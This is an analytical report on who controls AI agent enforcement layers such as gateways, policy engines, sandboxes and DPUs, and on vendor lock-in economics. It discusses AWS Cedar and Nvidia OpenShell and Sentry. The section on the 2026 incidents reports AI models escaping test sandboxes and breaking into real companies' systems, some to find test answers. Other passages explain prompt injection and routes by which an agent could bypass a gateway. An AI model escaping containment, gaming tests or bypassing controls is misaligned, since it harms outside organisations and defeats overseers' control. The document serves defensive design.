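# Who controls the enforcement layer when AI agent safety infrastructure belongs to a vendor

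## What an enforcement layer is and what controlling it means

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that acts through tools such as running code, calling services or changing files. The enforcement layer is the software and hardware outside the agent that allow or block its actions and record them. When a retailer lets an agent answer its customers, for example, the enforcement layer stops the agent from paying larger refunds than the retailer intended. A company can build this layer itself or buy it from the firms that supply its computing power. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers one with its service for hosting agents, and the chipmaker Nvidia released a set of enforcement components in 2026.

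Buying from such a supplier is attractive because the supplier knows the machines and has the staff to look after them. But it also gives the supplier a say over the agent's actions, and the customer may later want to leave that supplier or need to check on it. How much say the supplier has depends on which parts of the layer it keeps.

### One refund request, from model to tool

*Understanding Cedar policies*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, sets two requirements for a refund tool: only a user called John may process refunds, and no refund may exceed $500. Suppose John works on a retailer's service desk, and an agent working under his login receives a complaint from a customer who wants $620 back.

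The language model reads the complaint and produces text containing the name of the refund tool and the amount. This text can't move money by itself. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a model can affect the outside world only through an orchestrator, an ordinary program that reads the model's output and calls the tools named in it.

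The orchestrator can run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent can reach. A well-configured sandbox lets the refund request leave only through the gateway. If the agent could open its own connection to the payment system, it could bypass all later checks.

A gateway is a checkpoint through which an agent's calls to tools, models or networks must pass. A request arriving there includes the user's identity, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. It also includes details of the action, such as an amount, which come from the model's own output and so may be mistaken or planted by an attacker. A policy engine checks both against written rules and allows or denies the action. AWS's customers write those rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed.

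The engine denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches it. If none does and at least one "permit" rule matches, the engine allows the request. If no rule matches, the engine denies it. The $620 request fails because no permit rule covers it, even though nobody wrote a rule against it. A request for $120 would pass, and the refund tool would pay the customer. In both cases, a complete enforcement layer also records the request, the rule applied and the answer given in the decision log.

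When an agent asks which tools are available, AWS's gateway also leaves out those that the rules would always refuse, so the model gets no indication that they exist. Some systems add a check on a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor on a server's network path that can inspect and block traffic.

AWS's refund example contains a small error. The written requirement allows a refund of exactly $500, but the Cedar rule permits only amounts below 500, so the engine would refuse that refund. The engine would be working correctly, because it can apply only the rule it has. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a research system of the same name for authorising agents' actions, likewise states that the system's monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. Anyone can find AWS's error because the rule is public and a few lines long, but a fault inside the engine would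 be much harder for a customer to find.

### Why the checks sit outside the agent

AWS describes several other ways developers can restrain an agent. They can put instructions in the model's prompt or train the model to behave well, but language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so a model may follow an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's reply. This attack is known as prompt injection. Developers can also write checks into each tool, which is more reliable but scatters the security logic over many services. They can fix the agent's workflow in advance, but that removes most of the reason for using an agent. Or they can ask a person to approve each step, but the person eventually tires and approves everything.

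AWS has a commercial interest in favouring gateways because it sells one, but research reaches a similar conclusion. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that plan machine maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the "dominant defense pattern". One system it cites, CaMeL, runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from, and solves 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. *Tether* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that work through a computer's command line, reports that many companies also have a second language model review commands before they run. This reviewer is outside the agent, but misleading text may work on it too because it is also a language model.

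All of this supports moving enforcement out of the agent, but it does not settle whose machines should run the enforcement. A retailer could in principle operate its own gateway.

### The incidents of 2026

The need for outside controls became much more visible in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards off, and the models broke in to find the answers to the test. They escaped through a flaw in the component meant to restrict their network access. An investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part in the attack (ABC News, *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security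 incidents*, 2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot for us and for the world".

Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

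Meta and Google made similar disclosures. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 19 September that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing. Irregular says the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta during its tests were a single issue. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular told all four labs in late July, but they went public separately, with Google last.

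Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia had formed a coalition to share open security tools (Tech Wire Asia, 2026), and on 28 September it launched its Open Agent Safety Platform. A company vice-president said that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if labs had been using it, according to ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). This is a vendor's judgement of its own product, which nobody was running at the time. The market for such products predates the incidents. *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (Waters, 2026) described the platform's main software component in March. The incidents gave buyers a more pressing reason to want these products and vendors a stronger argument for selling them.

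### What a trustworthy checkpoint requires

Computer security has a standard for judging checkpoints of this kind. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that a malicious user could write a program that took over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use another program, data or a device, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. An agent open to prompt injection poses much the same problem as the malicious user, and a gateway with a policy engine is a reference monitor for that agent.

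The panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the "always invoked" requirement as the principle of complete mediation: every access to every object must be checked. They extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If John loses his authority over refunds at noon, a gateway that reuses the morning's "allow" will keep approving his refunds.

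The incidents of 2026 show how each requirement can go unmet. In the OpenAI case the models got through the barrier, so it was not tamper-proof. In the Anthropic case traffic reached the internet with no barrier in the way, which is a failure of mediation. AWS promises protection only for tool traffic that passes through the gateway, so a customer who leaves another route open has no protection on that route. The open connection at Irregular was also a failure of verification, because two companies relied on isolation that neither had adequately tested.

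### Where ownership matters most

A vendor can make an engine tamper-proof and unavoidable as well as a customer can, and often better. The vendor controls the machine the engine runs on, and an agent that takes over the customer's own systems may still be unable to reach an engine hosted elsewhere by the vendor. Anderson also offers some support for integration. The panel had little faith in security added to a finished system and wanted designers to build it in from the start, which the company that designs the system is well placed to do.

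Verification, by contrast, depends on who is allowed to inspect the system. Without it, the panel wrote, there is "no basis for certifying" a system as secure. One reason for the reluctance to certify existing systems, it said, was that their developers worked outside Air Force control. The manufacturer nearly always maintained the software, and when it did, no one could guarantee that the software contained no hidden entrances, or "trap doors". The panel proposed gathering the security functions into a few modules and having people with full clearance write them in a secure environment.

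A retailer does not face a hostile state and can reasonably accept less assurance, such as a contract and an outside audit. Even a customer with access to the code may be unable to check all of it. One Honeywell operating system that the panel examined had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyze completely. But a customer who cannot inspect an engine at all has to rely on the vendor, or an auditor the vendor lets in, to say what it does.

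Saltzer and Schroeder drew two further principles from the same concern. Under "open design", the mechanism should not be secret, so that a sceptical user can examine it before relying on it. Under "least common mechanism", designers should minimize what all users share and depend on, because a shared component has to satisfy every one of them. Irregular's test environment, where one issue reached four laboratories, illustrates the danger of sharing. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred components that a dissatisfied user could replace. This preference also connects verification to lock-in, since a customer who distrusts an engine but cannot replace it can do little about that distrust.

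Newer research aims to make verification easier. The core engine of *Agenra* comes with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and *Tether* takes a similar approach. Such proofs could spare a customer from reading the whole engine. However, they apply only to specific code, so the customer of a hosted service also needs evidence that the vendor is running that code. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it, can provide this evidence, but someone has to hold the signing keys.

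### Six powers that different parties can hold

Control of an enforcement layer is therefore not a single thing that a company either has or lacks. It consists of six powers.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Decide which actions the engine allows | The retailer sets John's $500 limit |
| Run the engine | Operate the checkpoint that answers each request | AWS evaluates refund requests at its gateway |
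| Change its code | Repair faults or alter how the engine reads rules | OpenAI hosted the flawed network component itself, but had to work with the outside company that made it to get a patch |
| Vouch for it | Sign the evidence of which software is running | A hardware maker's key signs an attestation for the refund engine |
| Hold its logs | Keep, search, disclose or delete the records | Anthropic could review past test runs because it had kept the transcripts |
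| Withdraw it | End the service, the licence or the support | A vendor closes its gateway, and the retailer must stop its refund agent or run it unchecked |

A customer may write every rule while the vendor holds the code, the signing keys and the logs. The retailer would then have full authority over what its agent may do, but very little means of showing what the engine had actually allowed. If the engine approved a $620 refund by mistake, the retailer would have to rely on the vendor's records to find out.

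Whoever runs an engine can also affect people who had no part in writing its rules. According to Nvidia's account in Tech Wire Asia, closed AI services blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack because their safeguards could not distinguish defence from attack. Nvidia was arguing for open models at the time, so it had a reason to stress the point.

Dividing the powers can strengthen protection. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys, held by different organisations, so that one error or breach of trust is not enough to defeat the protection. Combining powers is more worrying when one vendor runs the engine, vouches for it and holds its logs, because all the evidence about the vendor's performance then comes from the vendor itself. If the retailer or an independent auditor kept a full copy of the logs, the vendor could still run the engine but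 would find it much harder to hide a mistake.

### When the layer is a lock-in point

Lock-in occurs when switching costs, meaning what a customer must spend or risk to move to another supplier, keep the customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Customer loyalty and high switching costs don't prove lock-in, because the customer may prefer the product it has. A retailer that moves its agents to another cloud must pay to move data and software, whoever supplied the gateway. The enforcement layer is therefore a lock-in point only if it adds enough to the switching costs to keep some customers who would otherwise leave.

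Auditability and interoperability also depend on who holds the six powers. Auditability means that someone other than the vendor can verify that the engine applied the rules. Interoperability means that products from different suppliers can work together through known interfaces, which makes it easier to reuse one product's rules, identities and logs in another (portability). A layer can be strong in auditability and weak in interoperability, or the reverse. For example, a retailer might have perfect logs to show an auditor but rules that work only with its current vendor's engine, or it might be able to copy its refund rules to a new supplier in an afternoon but be unable to check how the old engine applied them.

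## Economic theory: when a bundled safety layer locks customers in

Economists have studied since the 1980s how vendors profit from switching costs and whether customers lose as a result. Their examples include mainframe computers, bank accounts and telephone networks, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI. None of these papers models an enforcement layer, so applying their results to one requires checking whether their assumptions hold.

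### Bargains first, higher prices later

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, describes a simple model with two identical vendors, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs a vendor c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching vendors between periods costs the customer s. Neither vendor can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second.

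The solution starts with the second period, when the rival can offer to serve the customer at cost, c₂, but the customer must also pay s to switch. The current vendor can therefore charge just under c₂ + s without losing the customer. In the first period, both vendors know that the winner will later collect this extra s, so they compete until the price falls to c₁ − s. Over both periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching were free.

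A customer who pays a high renewal price thus hasn't necessarily lost out. Because the vendors compete, even a customer who doesn't foresee the increase gets the early discount.

But the discount often fails to repay the customer in full. Farrell and Klemperer point out that an introductory price may have to be negative to give back all the later profit, and that very low prices can attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends. A vendor that already gives its enforcement layer away cannot cut the price further, so any further compensation must come from a discount on something else, such as computing power. Vendors may also spend their expected profits on marketing instead of lower prices. Even when customers pay a fair total over time, they tend to buy too much while the price is low and too little once it is high.

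If a vendor has to charge old and new customers the same price, a low price wins new customers but gives up profit on those who would have stayed anyway. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that, on balance, switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

### What a $600,000 exit cost allows a vendor to charge

Suppose leaving its vendor would cost the retailer $600,000, and the retailer expects to run agents for three more years. A rival offers an equally good service for $1 million a year. Ignoring interest, switching saves money only if the rival is more than $200,000 a year cheaper, so the current vendor can charge up to $1.2 million a year before the retailer has a financial reason to leave. The maximum surcharge per year is the exit cost divided by the number of years over which the customer can recover it.

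| Exit cost | One year left | Three years left | Five years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $150,000 a year | $50,000 a year | $30,000 a year |
| $600,000 | $600,000 a year | $200,000 a year | $120,000 a year |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 a year | $400,000 a year | $240,000 a year |

A short horizon makes the annual surcharge larger because the retailer has less time to earn back the cost of moving. The total surcharge is the same in each row. A rival can lower the surcharge by paying part of the moving cost. If it contributed $300,000, the three-year limit would fall from $200,000 a year to $100,000.

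The enforcement layer accounts for only part of this exit cost. If moving data and other software accounts for $450,000, the layer adds $150,000, or $50,000 a year over three years. This raises the saving the retailer needs to justify switching from $150,000 to $200,000 a year, so the layer changes its decision only if the rival's offer would save an amount between the two.

Exit costs can also grow with use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that adapts a general-purpose AI model for its own customers. Adapting a model becomes cheaper as the company gains experience with it, but some of that experience is useless with a rival's model. A retailer's staff could similarly learn how one policy engine behaves and which mistakes to expect. The $600,000 exit cost might then have been $200,000 in the first year, before the staff had learned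 much or written many rules.

### Worse protection instead of higher prices

A vendor can also take advantage of locked-in customers by lowering quality, and Farrell and Klemperer note that a contract that fixes only the price doesn't easily solve this problem. This is a particular concern with safety products because the retailer will see a price increase on its invoice but may not notice that its vendor has begun to test the engine less thoroughly.

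*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this problem for AI vendors in general. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Evidence of a fault is useful only if the customer can act on it, for example by leaving or obtaining compensation. The model therefore divides the value of this recourse by 1 + s, where s is again the switching cost. If s is 9, the recourse is worth a tenth as much as it would be to a customer who could leave freely.

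As switching costs rise, the customer monitors less and the regulator has less evidence to justify penalizing the vendor. The vendor then has less reason to prevent harm, but it still makes its system just auditable enough to meet buyers' formal requirements. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 0.37. Lowering the switching cost from 9 to 1 brings it down to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The inputs were chosen for illustration, so these figures are not estimates for any real product. The model also leaves out reputation, which gives real vendors another reason to prevent harm. Its most useful result for customers is that sufficiently strong audit rights work at any level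 of lock-in. A retailer that would find it too expensive to switch vendors later could still protect itself by insisting on independent audits before it signs.

### Network effects and the choice to be compatible

Other customers' choices can also make it harder to leave. A network effect occurs when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects, such as a telephone becoming more useful as more people have one, from indirect effects, such as a popular computer attracting more software. It also mentions that foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew that fewer mechanics could service them.

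Direct network effects are probably weak for enforcement layers. A retailer's gateway doesn't stop more bad refunds when a bank adopts the same one. Indirect effects are more plausible, since toolmakers may support the most popular gateway first, and more engineers and auditors may learn its policy language.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers choose a product partly by how many other people they expect to use it. If everyone expects one firm to dominate, customers will pay more for its product, and it may dominate for that reason alone. But if competing products work together, their users form a single network, and a large firm loses the advantage of its size. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. Small firms tend to favor it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits.

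The outcome also depends on who can make products compatible. A common standard needs the agreement of every firm adopting it, so a large firm can refuse, whereas one firm can build an adapter on its own. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell developed a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. Because Cedar is open source, a rival of AWS could likewise build its own engine for Cedar rules without AWS's cooperation. But a decision log format common to all vendors would need the large vendors to take part.

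A vendor can offer an open policy language and still expect to keep its customers. Xu and colleagues find that a developer's best strategy depends on how much customers learn by using its product. When they learn little, the developer charges a high fee, is fully open and accepts that customers will leave later. When they learn more, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make switching harder. When they learn a great deal, it lowers the fee and becomes more open again, because their experience is enough to keep them. This last strategy is less likely to work if what customers have learned also applies to a rival's product.

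### Why a chip or cloud seller gives software away

Vendors also have a simpler reason to give an enforcement layer away. Computing power and enforcement are complements, so a customer gets more value from each when it has the other. Suppose the retailer will pay at most $1 million a year for an agent service it trusts. A $100,000 enforcement layer would leave $900,000 for computing power, while a free one would leave the full $1 million. Free enforcement may also attract some companies that would not have run agents without good controls.

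A seller of chips or cloud services can profit from giving away enforcement software that increases demand for computing, even if customers can replace the software whenever they like. But if the software runs equally well everywhere, the seller's competitors also benefit from the extra demand. A seller with a large share of the computing market may not mind, because it will receive much of the new spending. A smaller seller has more reason to make the software work best on its own machines.

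Independent suppliers of enforcement software have no chips or cloud services to sell, so they have to charge for a product that a much larger company gives away. Customers benefit from the low price now, but later there may be no independent supplier left.

### Can a monopolist gain by tying?

Tying means selling one product only together with another, or making it work fully only with the other. US courts long treated tying harshly because they believed a monopolist could use it to gain a second monopoly. Critics associated with the University of Chicago replied that the second monopoly would bring in no extra profit.

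*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that needs one second of computer time and ten punch cards. Cards cost one cent each on the open market, so a computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the computer time. If the monopolist forces the customer to buy its cards at ten cents each, the cards alone cost $1 and the customer will pay nothing for the computer time. The monopolist can take its profit only once, so critics argued that firms must tie for reasons other than a second monopoly profit, such as lower costs or protecting their reputation.

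Whinston showed that this argument assumes the second market is competitive and small suppliers can produce as cheaply as large ones. If suppliers instead have large fixed costs, tying can take away so many of a rival's sales that the rival has to close. But Whinston found that the critics were right in one important case. If every use of the second product requires the monopolist's main product, the monopolist gains nothing by driving out rivals in the second market, because a better second product makes its main product more valuable.

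The result changes if customers have an inferior alternative to the main product or if the second product has other uses. The monopolist may then profit from excluding its rival, but only if it can commit to the tie, for example by building it into the product's design.

A monopolist may also tie to protect the monopoly it already has. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) considers a rival that has a better version of the second product and might later enter the main market. If tying keeps the rival out of the second market, the rival has less reason to enter the main one. This could explain why Microsoft built its Internet Explorer browser into Windows, since a successful rival browser might have developed into a substitute for Windows.

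Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets*, show that tying can be profitable even when the main product is essential, if customers will later buy upgrades of the second product. Leasing the products instead of selling them removes this motive, unless customers also face switching costs. Cloud customers rent their computing power, but switching costs could still give a cloud vendor a reason to tie.

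In the newest of these theories, from *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025), some customers value the main product so highly that they will accept a bundle even if they prefer a rival's version of the second product. These customers give the bundled version a guaranteed group of users, and network effects then make it attractive to everyone else. This requires neither a commitment nor the exit of a rival. For complements, the theory works only if customers also have an inferior alternative to the main product. The vendor's advantage disappears if all customers can use both versions of the second product at no cost.

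### Testing the assumptions

Applying these theories to a free enforcement layer that works best on its seller's hardware first requires knowing whether the seller has a monopoly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, compares markets on an index of concentration. Cloud services score about 1,410, which is below the level at which US regulators presume a merger to be a problem. Memory scores 4,174 and chip packaging 8,100, but these are inputs to AI chips, so the figures don't measure a chip designer's power over its customers.

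A customer can depend on one vendor even when the market has several. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models how AI providers could disadvantage companies that build on their services, argues that many large customers do because of their data, software design and specialized tools. A vendor's monopoly over a customer may therefore begin only after the customer has adopted its services.

The critics' strongest case also requires the seller's hardware to be essential for every use of an enforcement layer. It usually isn't, because companies on other clouds and chips need enforcement too, and a supplier of an independent gateway can sell to all of them. Whinston's exceptions may therefore apply, especially since security software has high fixed costs and a supplier that loses many customers may be unable to continue.

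Much then depends on whether customers can undo the tie. Carlton and Waldman's 2005 paper finds that if customers can add a rival's product to the bundle, tying has the same effect as setting the price of the second product to zero. Under tying theory, a retailer that can switch off the free engine and run a competitor's on the same hardware simply gets a free product. The tie becomes harder to undo if the seller's engine can use hardware functions that competing engines can't, such as blocking traffic on a DPU or obtaining a signed attestation. Whether the seller's engine also runs on other companies' hardware affects how much the retailer must pay to leave, but not whether competitors can serve the retailer while it stays.

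Carlton and Waldman's earlier theory, about protecting an existing monopoly, fits less exactly, because a company that makes gateways is unlikely to start making chips. But *The Inference Bottleneck* observes that gateways which route requests among several providers may lower switching costs over time. An independent gateway could therefore weaken a cloud vendor's hold on its customers without competing with the vendor directly, which gives the vendor a reason to prefer that customers use its own gateway.

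### The case for integration

Buying the enforcement layer and the computing power from one company can also make customers better off, partly because two separate sellers with market power each add a profit margin without considering the sales the other loses. Suppose 100 companies value a complete agent system at amounts spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and that serving one more company costs nothing. A single seller of the whole system earns most by charging $50,000, and about 50 companies buy. If one monopolist sells the computing power and another sells the enforcement layer, each will charge about $33,300, so the system costs about $66,700 and only about 33 companies buy it. The single seller earns more than the two separate sellers combined, and customers pay less.

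This argument requires both sellers to have market power. If several companies compete to supply enforcement software, or if good open-source software is available, there is little or no second margin to remove.

Integration can also save effort. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper otherwise concerned with the dangers of concentration, accepts that integration can reduce transaction costs and deliver a coherent service. If the retailer's agent pays a refund it should have refused, the retailer knows whom to call if it has only one supplier. With two suppliers, the gateway's maker may blame the cloud's network settings while the cloud company blames the gateway.

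Some protection needs hardware as well as software. An agent that takes over a server's main processor may be able to disable any enforcement software running there, but a DPU can still block its traffic. The company that designs the hardware can build and test the hardware and software together.

Integration may commit customers to the vendor's own product when a rival's would suit them better. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a developer's merger with the company that adapts its model removes the fee between them and encourages more adaptation. The merger benefits consumers if experience with the developer's model is valuable enough, but it can harm them if experience matters little and a rival's model would have been cheaper to adapt.

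None of these benefits requires the vendor to hold all six control powers. The vendor has to answer for faults and run the part of the layer built into its hardware, but the retailer can keep its own logs and write its rules in a language that other engines can read.

### How large are the costs?

The models show how a switching cost affects prices and quality, but they take its size as given. Recent papers differ on how large it is likely to be. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that dependence on AI infrastructure is generally less binding than dependence on business applications, because several providers offer comparable services and a company can take its own code with it when it switches. This argument applies to rules written for one vendor's engine only if another engine can read them.

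*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists permissions, credentials and access policies among the costs of leaving US AI companies. It cites an estimate that moving more usage to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy, and infers that users pay a considerable premium to stay with their current providers. However, that premium also covers reliability and integration, which customers may want for their own sake. The estimate is for AI models and does not isolate the cost of replacing an enforcement layer. The paper concludes that switching costs may slow customers down but won't stop them from leaving if the price difference becomes large enough.

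Switching costs are hard to measure even for ordinary products. Farrell and Klemperer found only a few studies that had tried to measure them directly, and most of those inferred the cost from what customers did. One study of breakfast cereal concluded that households acted as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Some of that figure may reflect habit or taste. To find out how much of its $600,000 exit cost comes from the enforcement layer, the retailer would have to list the rules, identities and logs it needs to move and work out what each would cost to rebuild elsewhere.

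## Vendor documents: what four agent platforms keep and what they hand over

To find out what it could take to another supplier, a retailer can start with the vendors' technical documents. Nvidia, AWS, Google and Microsoft all let customers write the rules for their agents. They differ in who holds the other five control powers: running the engine, changing its code, vouching for it, holding its logs and withdrawing it. Nvidia gives customers nearly all of these powers with OpenShell, which is open source, but keeps several with Sentry, a companion product that needs Nvidia's hardware. The three cloud companies mostly run the checkpoint themselves and publish some of the software around it.

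### OpenShell: an engine that customers run themselves

OpenShell is the main software component of Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform. According to *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Nvidia released it in March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for free. It is irrevocable, so Nvidia could stop publishing new versions but could not revoke the rights to those already released. Nvidia's product page, *OpenShell*, divides the software into a sandbox, a supervisor, a gateway and a policy prover.

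The sandbox contains the agent and any programs the agent starts. According to an overview from Nvidia, the sandbox uses two security features of Linux. Landlock limits the agent to files the operator has listed, and seccomp blocks dangerous requests to the operating system, such as attempts to gain administrator rights. The retailer could let its agent read the refund handbook, for example, but not the file containing the payment system's password. The operator sets these limits when creating the sandbox and has to create a new sandbox to change them.

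The supervisor checks everything that leaves the sandbox. For each connection, it looks at the destination, the port and the program that opened it, then queries Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. For some types of traffic it can also distinguish reading from writing, so the retailer's agent could look up an order without being able to change it. The agent never receives the real password for the order system. The supervisor inserts it after the request has passed the checks.

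Nvidia's third part, the OpenShell Gateway, is a management server. Despite its name, an agent's ordinary requests do not pass through it. It stores the rules, sends them to the supervisors, creates and removes sandboxes, and collects logs. According to Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works*, a supervisor that loses contact with the gateway continues with the last rules it received. A network fault therefore doesn't leave the agent unguarded, but the supervisor would miss any withdrawal of the agent's access while out of contact. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same danger in reusing earlier checks.

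The policy prover checks a policy's rules against an outer boundary that the operator sets, such as "no agent may write to the payroll system". It uses formal logic either to prove that the policy stays within the boundary or to find a specific action that would cross it. It accounts for permissions that come from connected services, which a person reading the policy could easily overlook. The proof covers only the permissions that the prover models, and it doesn't show whether the operator chose the right boundary.

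Nvidia's documents conflict on where the supervisor runs. *How OpenShell Works* places it inside every sandbox, where it starts first and then launches the agent with fewer privileges than its own. Nvidia (2026), in an October blog post on the OpenShell reference architecture, states that it runs "completely separate to the sandbox". An agent that escaped its restricted process through a flaw could reach a supervisor in the same sandbox more easily than one outside it. The code is public, so a customer can check which description fits the version it installs.

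Whoever runs OpenShell keeps the logs. According to Nvidia, they record every decision to allow or deny a connection, with the destination, the program and the reason. Nvidia promises in *Which AI agent sandbox runs fully on-premise with auditable policy-as-code* (2026), a marketing page, that no component reports back to Nvidia or any other outside service. The retailer can test this by watching the traffic that leaves its network, and it can give an auditor a full copy of the logs without asking Nvidia.

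### Which machines can run OpenShell

OpenShell works with Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or virtual machines, all of which are common on servers without Nvidia parts. A developer can run the whole system on one workstation, and a larger company can run the OpenShell Gateway as a shared service on a Kubernetes cluster. The same commands work in both setups, so staff should need little retraining to move from one to the other.

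This range implies that ordinary Intel and Arm servers can run the software. Nvidia's Vera processor uses the Arm instruction set, and the cloud company CoreWeave has compared agent sandboxes on Vera and on an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make. But Nvidia may not support the software on every processor that can run it. A customer with Intel servers would want Nvidia to state in writing which processors it tests and which ones it will fix faults on.

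Speed gives customers a reason to choose Nvidia's hardware. CoreWeave found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on the x86 processor and that agents completed their work loop 1.8 times as fast. One rack could support more than 11,000 agent environments at once. CoreWeave's business depends heavily on Nvidia's chips, so it has an interest in the results. Even if the figures hold elsewhere, a slower server can enforce the same rules, so a customer who left Nvidia's hardware would pay more to run its agents but keep its software protection.

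### Sentry: a second guard on separate hardware

OpenShell runs on the same server as the agents it restrains, so an agent that took over the server could disable OpenShell. Sentry instead runs on the BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU) with its own processor and memory.

In its October description of Sentry, Nvidia (2026) explains that agents' traffic passes through a gateway called DOCA Tower. Nvidia built Tower on Envoy, an open-source program that many companies use to direct network traffic. Tower decrypts each request, checks it against OPA rules and forwards it if the rules allow. It also inspects replies. Whoever operates Tower can therefore read the agent's prompts, the customer data in them and the model's answers. A retailer that has its own servers would keep this information to itself, but if it rents servers, the cloud company might operate the DPU.

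A second component, DOCA Argus, reads the server's memory from the DPU. It can check whether the agent's software still matches an approved version, and Sentry can use the result when deciding what to allow. If an attacker replaced the retailer's agent with an altered copy that still had John's valid login, Sentry could refuse the copy's requests because the software had changed, while a gateway that checked only the login would accept them.

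Sentry can also use specialised AI models to spot unusual behaviour in an agent's communications. These models may catch attacks that no rule covers, but they can also make mistakes, including some that made developers want a deterministic engine. A customer would need to know which decisions come from OPA rules and which come from a model.

Sentry gets much of its power from the DPU's position. In Nvidia's reference design, agents run on Vera servers, the models they consult run on other machines, and the DPU, BlueField-4, is on the server's only path to the model. Nvidia (2026) lists control of this path among five principles for agent safety in its September post launching the safety platform. An agent has to consult its model before each new step, so blocking the path stops it from planning further. But a program the agent had already started could keep running until the sandbox or the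 DPU stopped it.

This protection depends on how the server is built and wired. If the agent could reach a model through a second network card, or if a model ran on the same server, the agent could bypass the DPU. Customers who assemble their own systems would need to check for such routes themselves. Those who buy a complete Nvidia system can leave more of that checking to Nvidia, which is a benefit of buying the hardware and software together.

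Sentry keeps tamper-evident records on the DPU and can send them to other security systems. Hardware-backed signatures on its telemetry help show where the records came from. This evidence is harder for a compromised server to falsify than an ordinary log file, but it still depends on Nvidia's hardware and the code running on that hardware.

### Where Nvidia's openness stops

Sentry uses DOCA, which Nvidia describes as the software platform for its BlueField DPUs and ConnectX network cards. A retailer leaving Nvidia's hardware could keep OpenShell but not Sentry. It could run Envoy and OPA on ordinary servers and reuse some of its rules. Rules that relied on Argus to inspect the agent's memory would need another source of information, and separate hardware would no longer protect the gateway.

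Nvidia calls the whole platform an "open reference system design", but publishing a design does not by itself give customers rights over the code. The Apache licence on OpenShell does not cover Sentry or DOCA, so a buyer has to check the terms of each. Tower contains Envoy and uses OPA, but the licences of both projects allow companies to build closed products from them. Nvidia's download page *DOCA Argus* lists four signed releases of the component from September 2025 to September 2026. The signatures let a customer confirm that a release came from Nvidia unaltered, but they don't provide the source code or permission to repair it.

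Customers who buy Nvidia's newest systems will usually have the DPU that Sentry requires, because Nvidia builds BlueField-4 into every compute and storage system in its Vera Rubin range. Sentry therefore adds little to their hardware costs, while a competing watchdog that needed its own hardware would add more. This is close to the bundling that economists analyse in tying theory.

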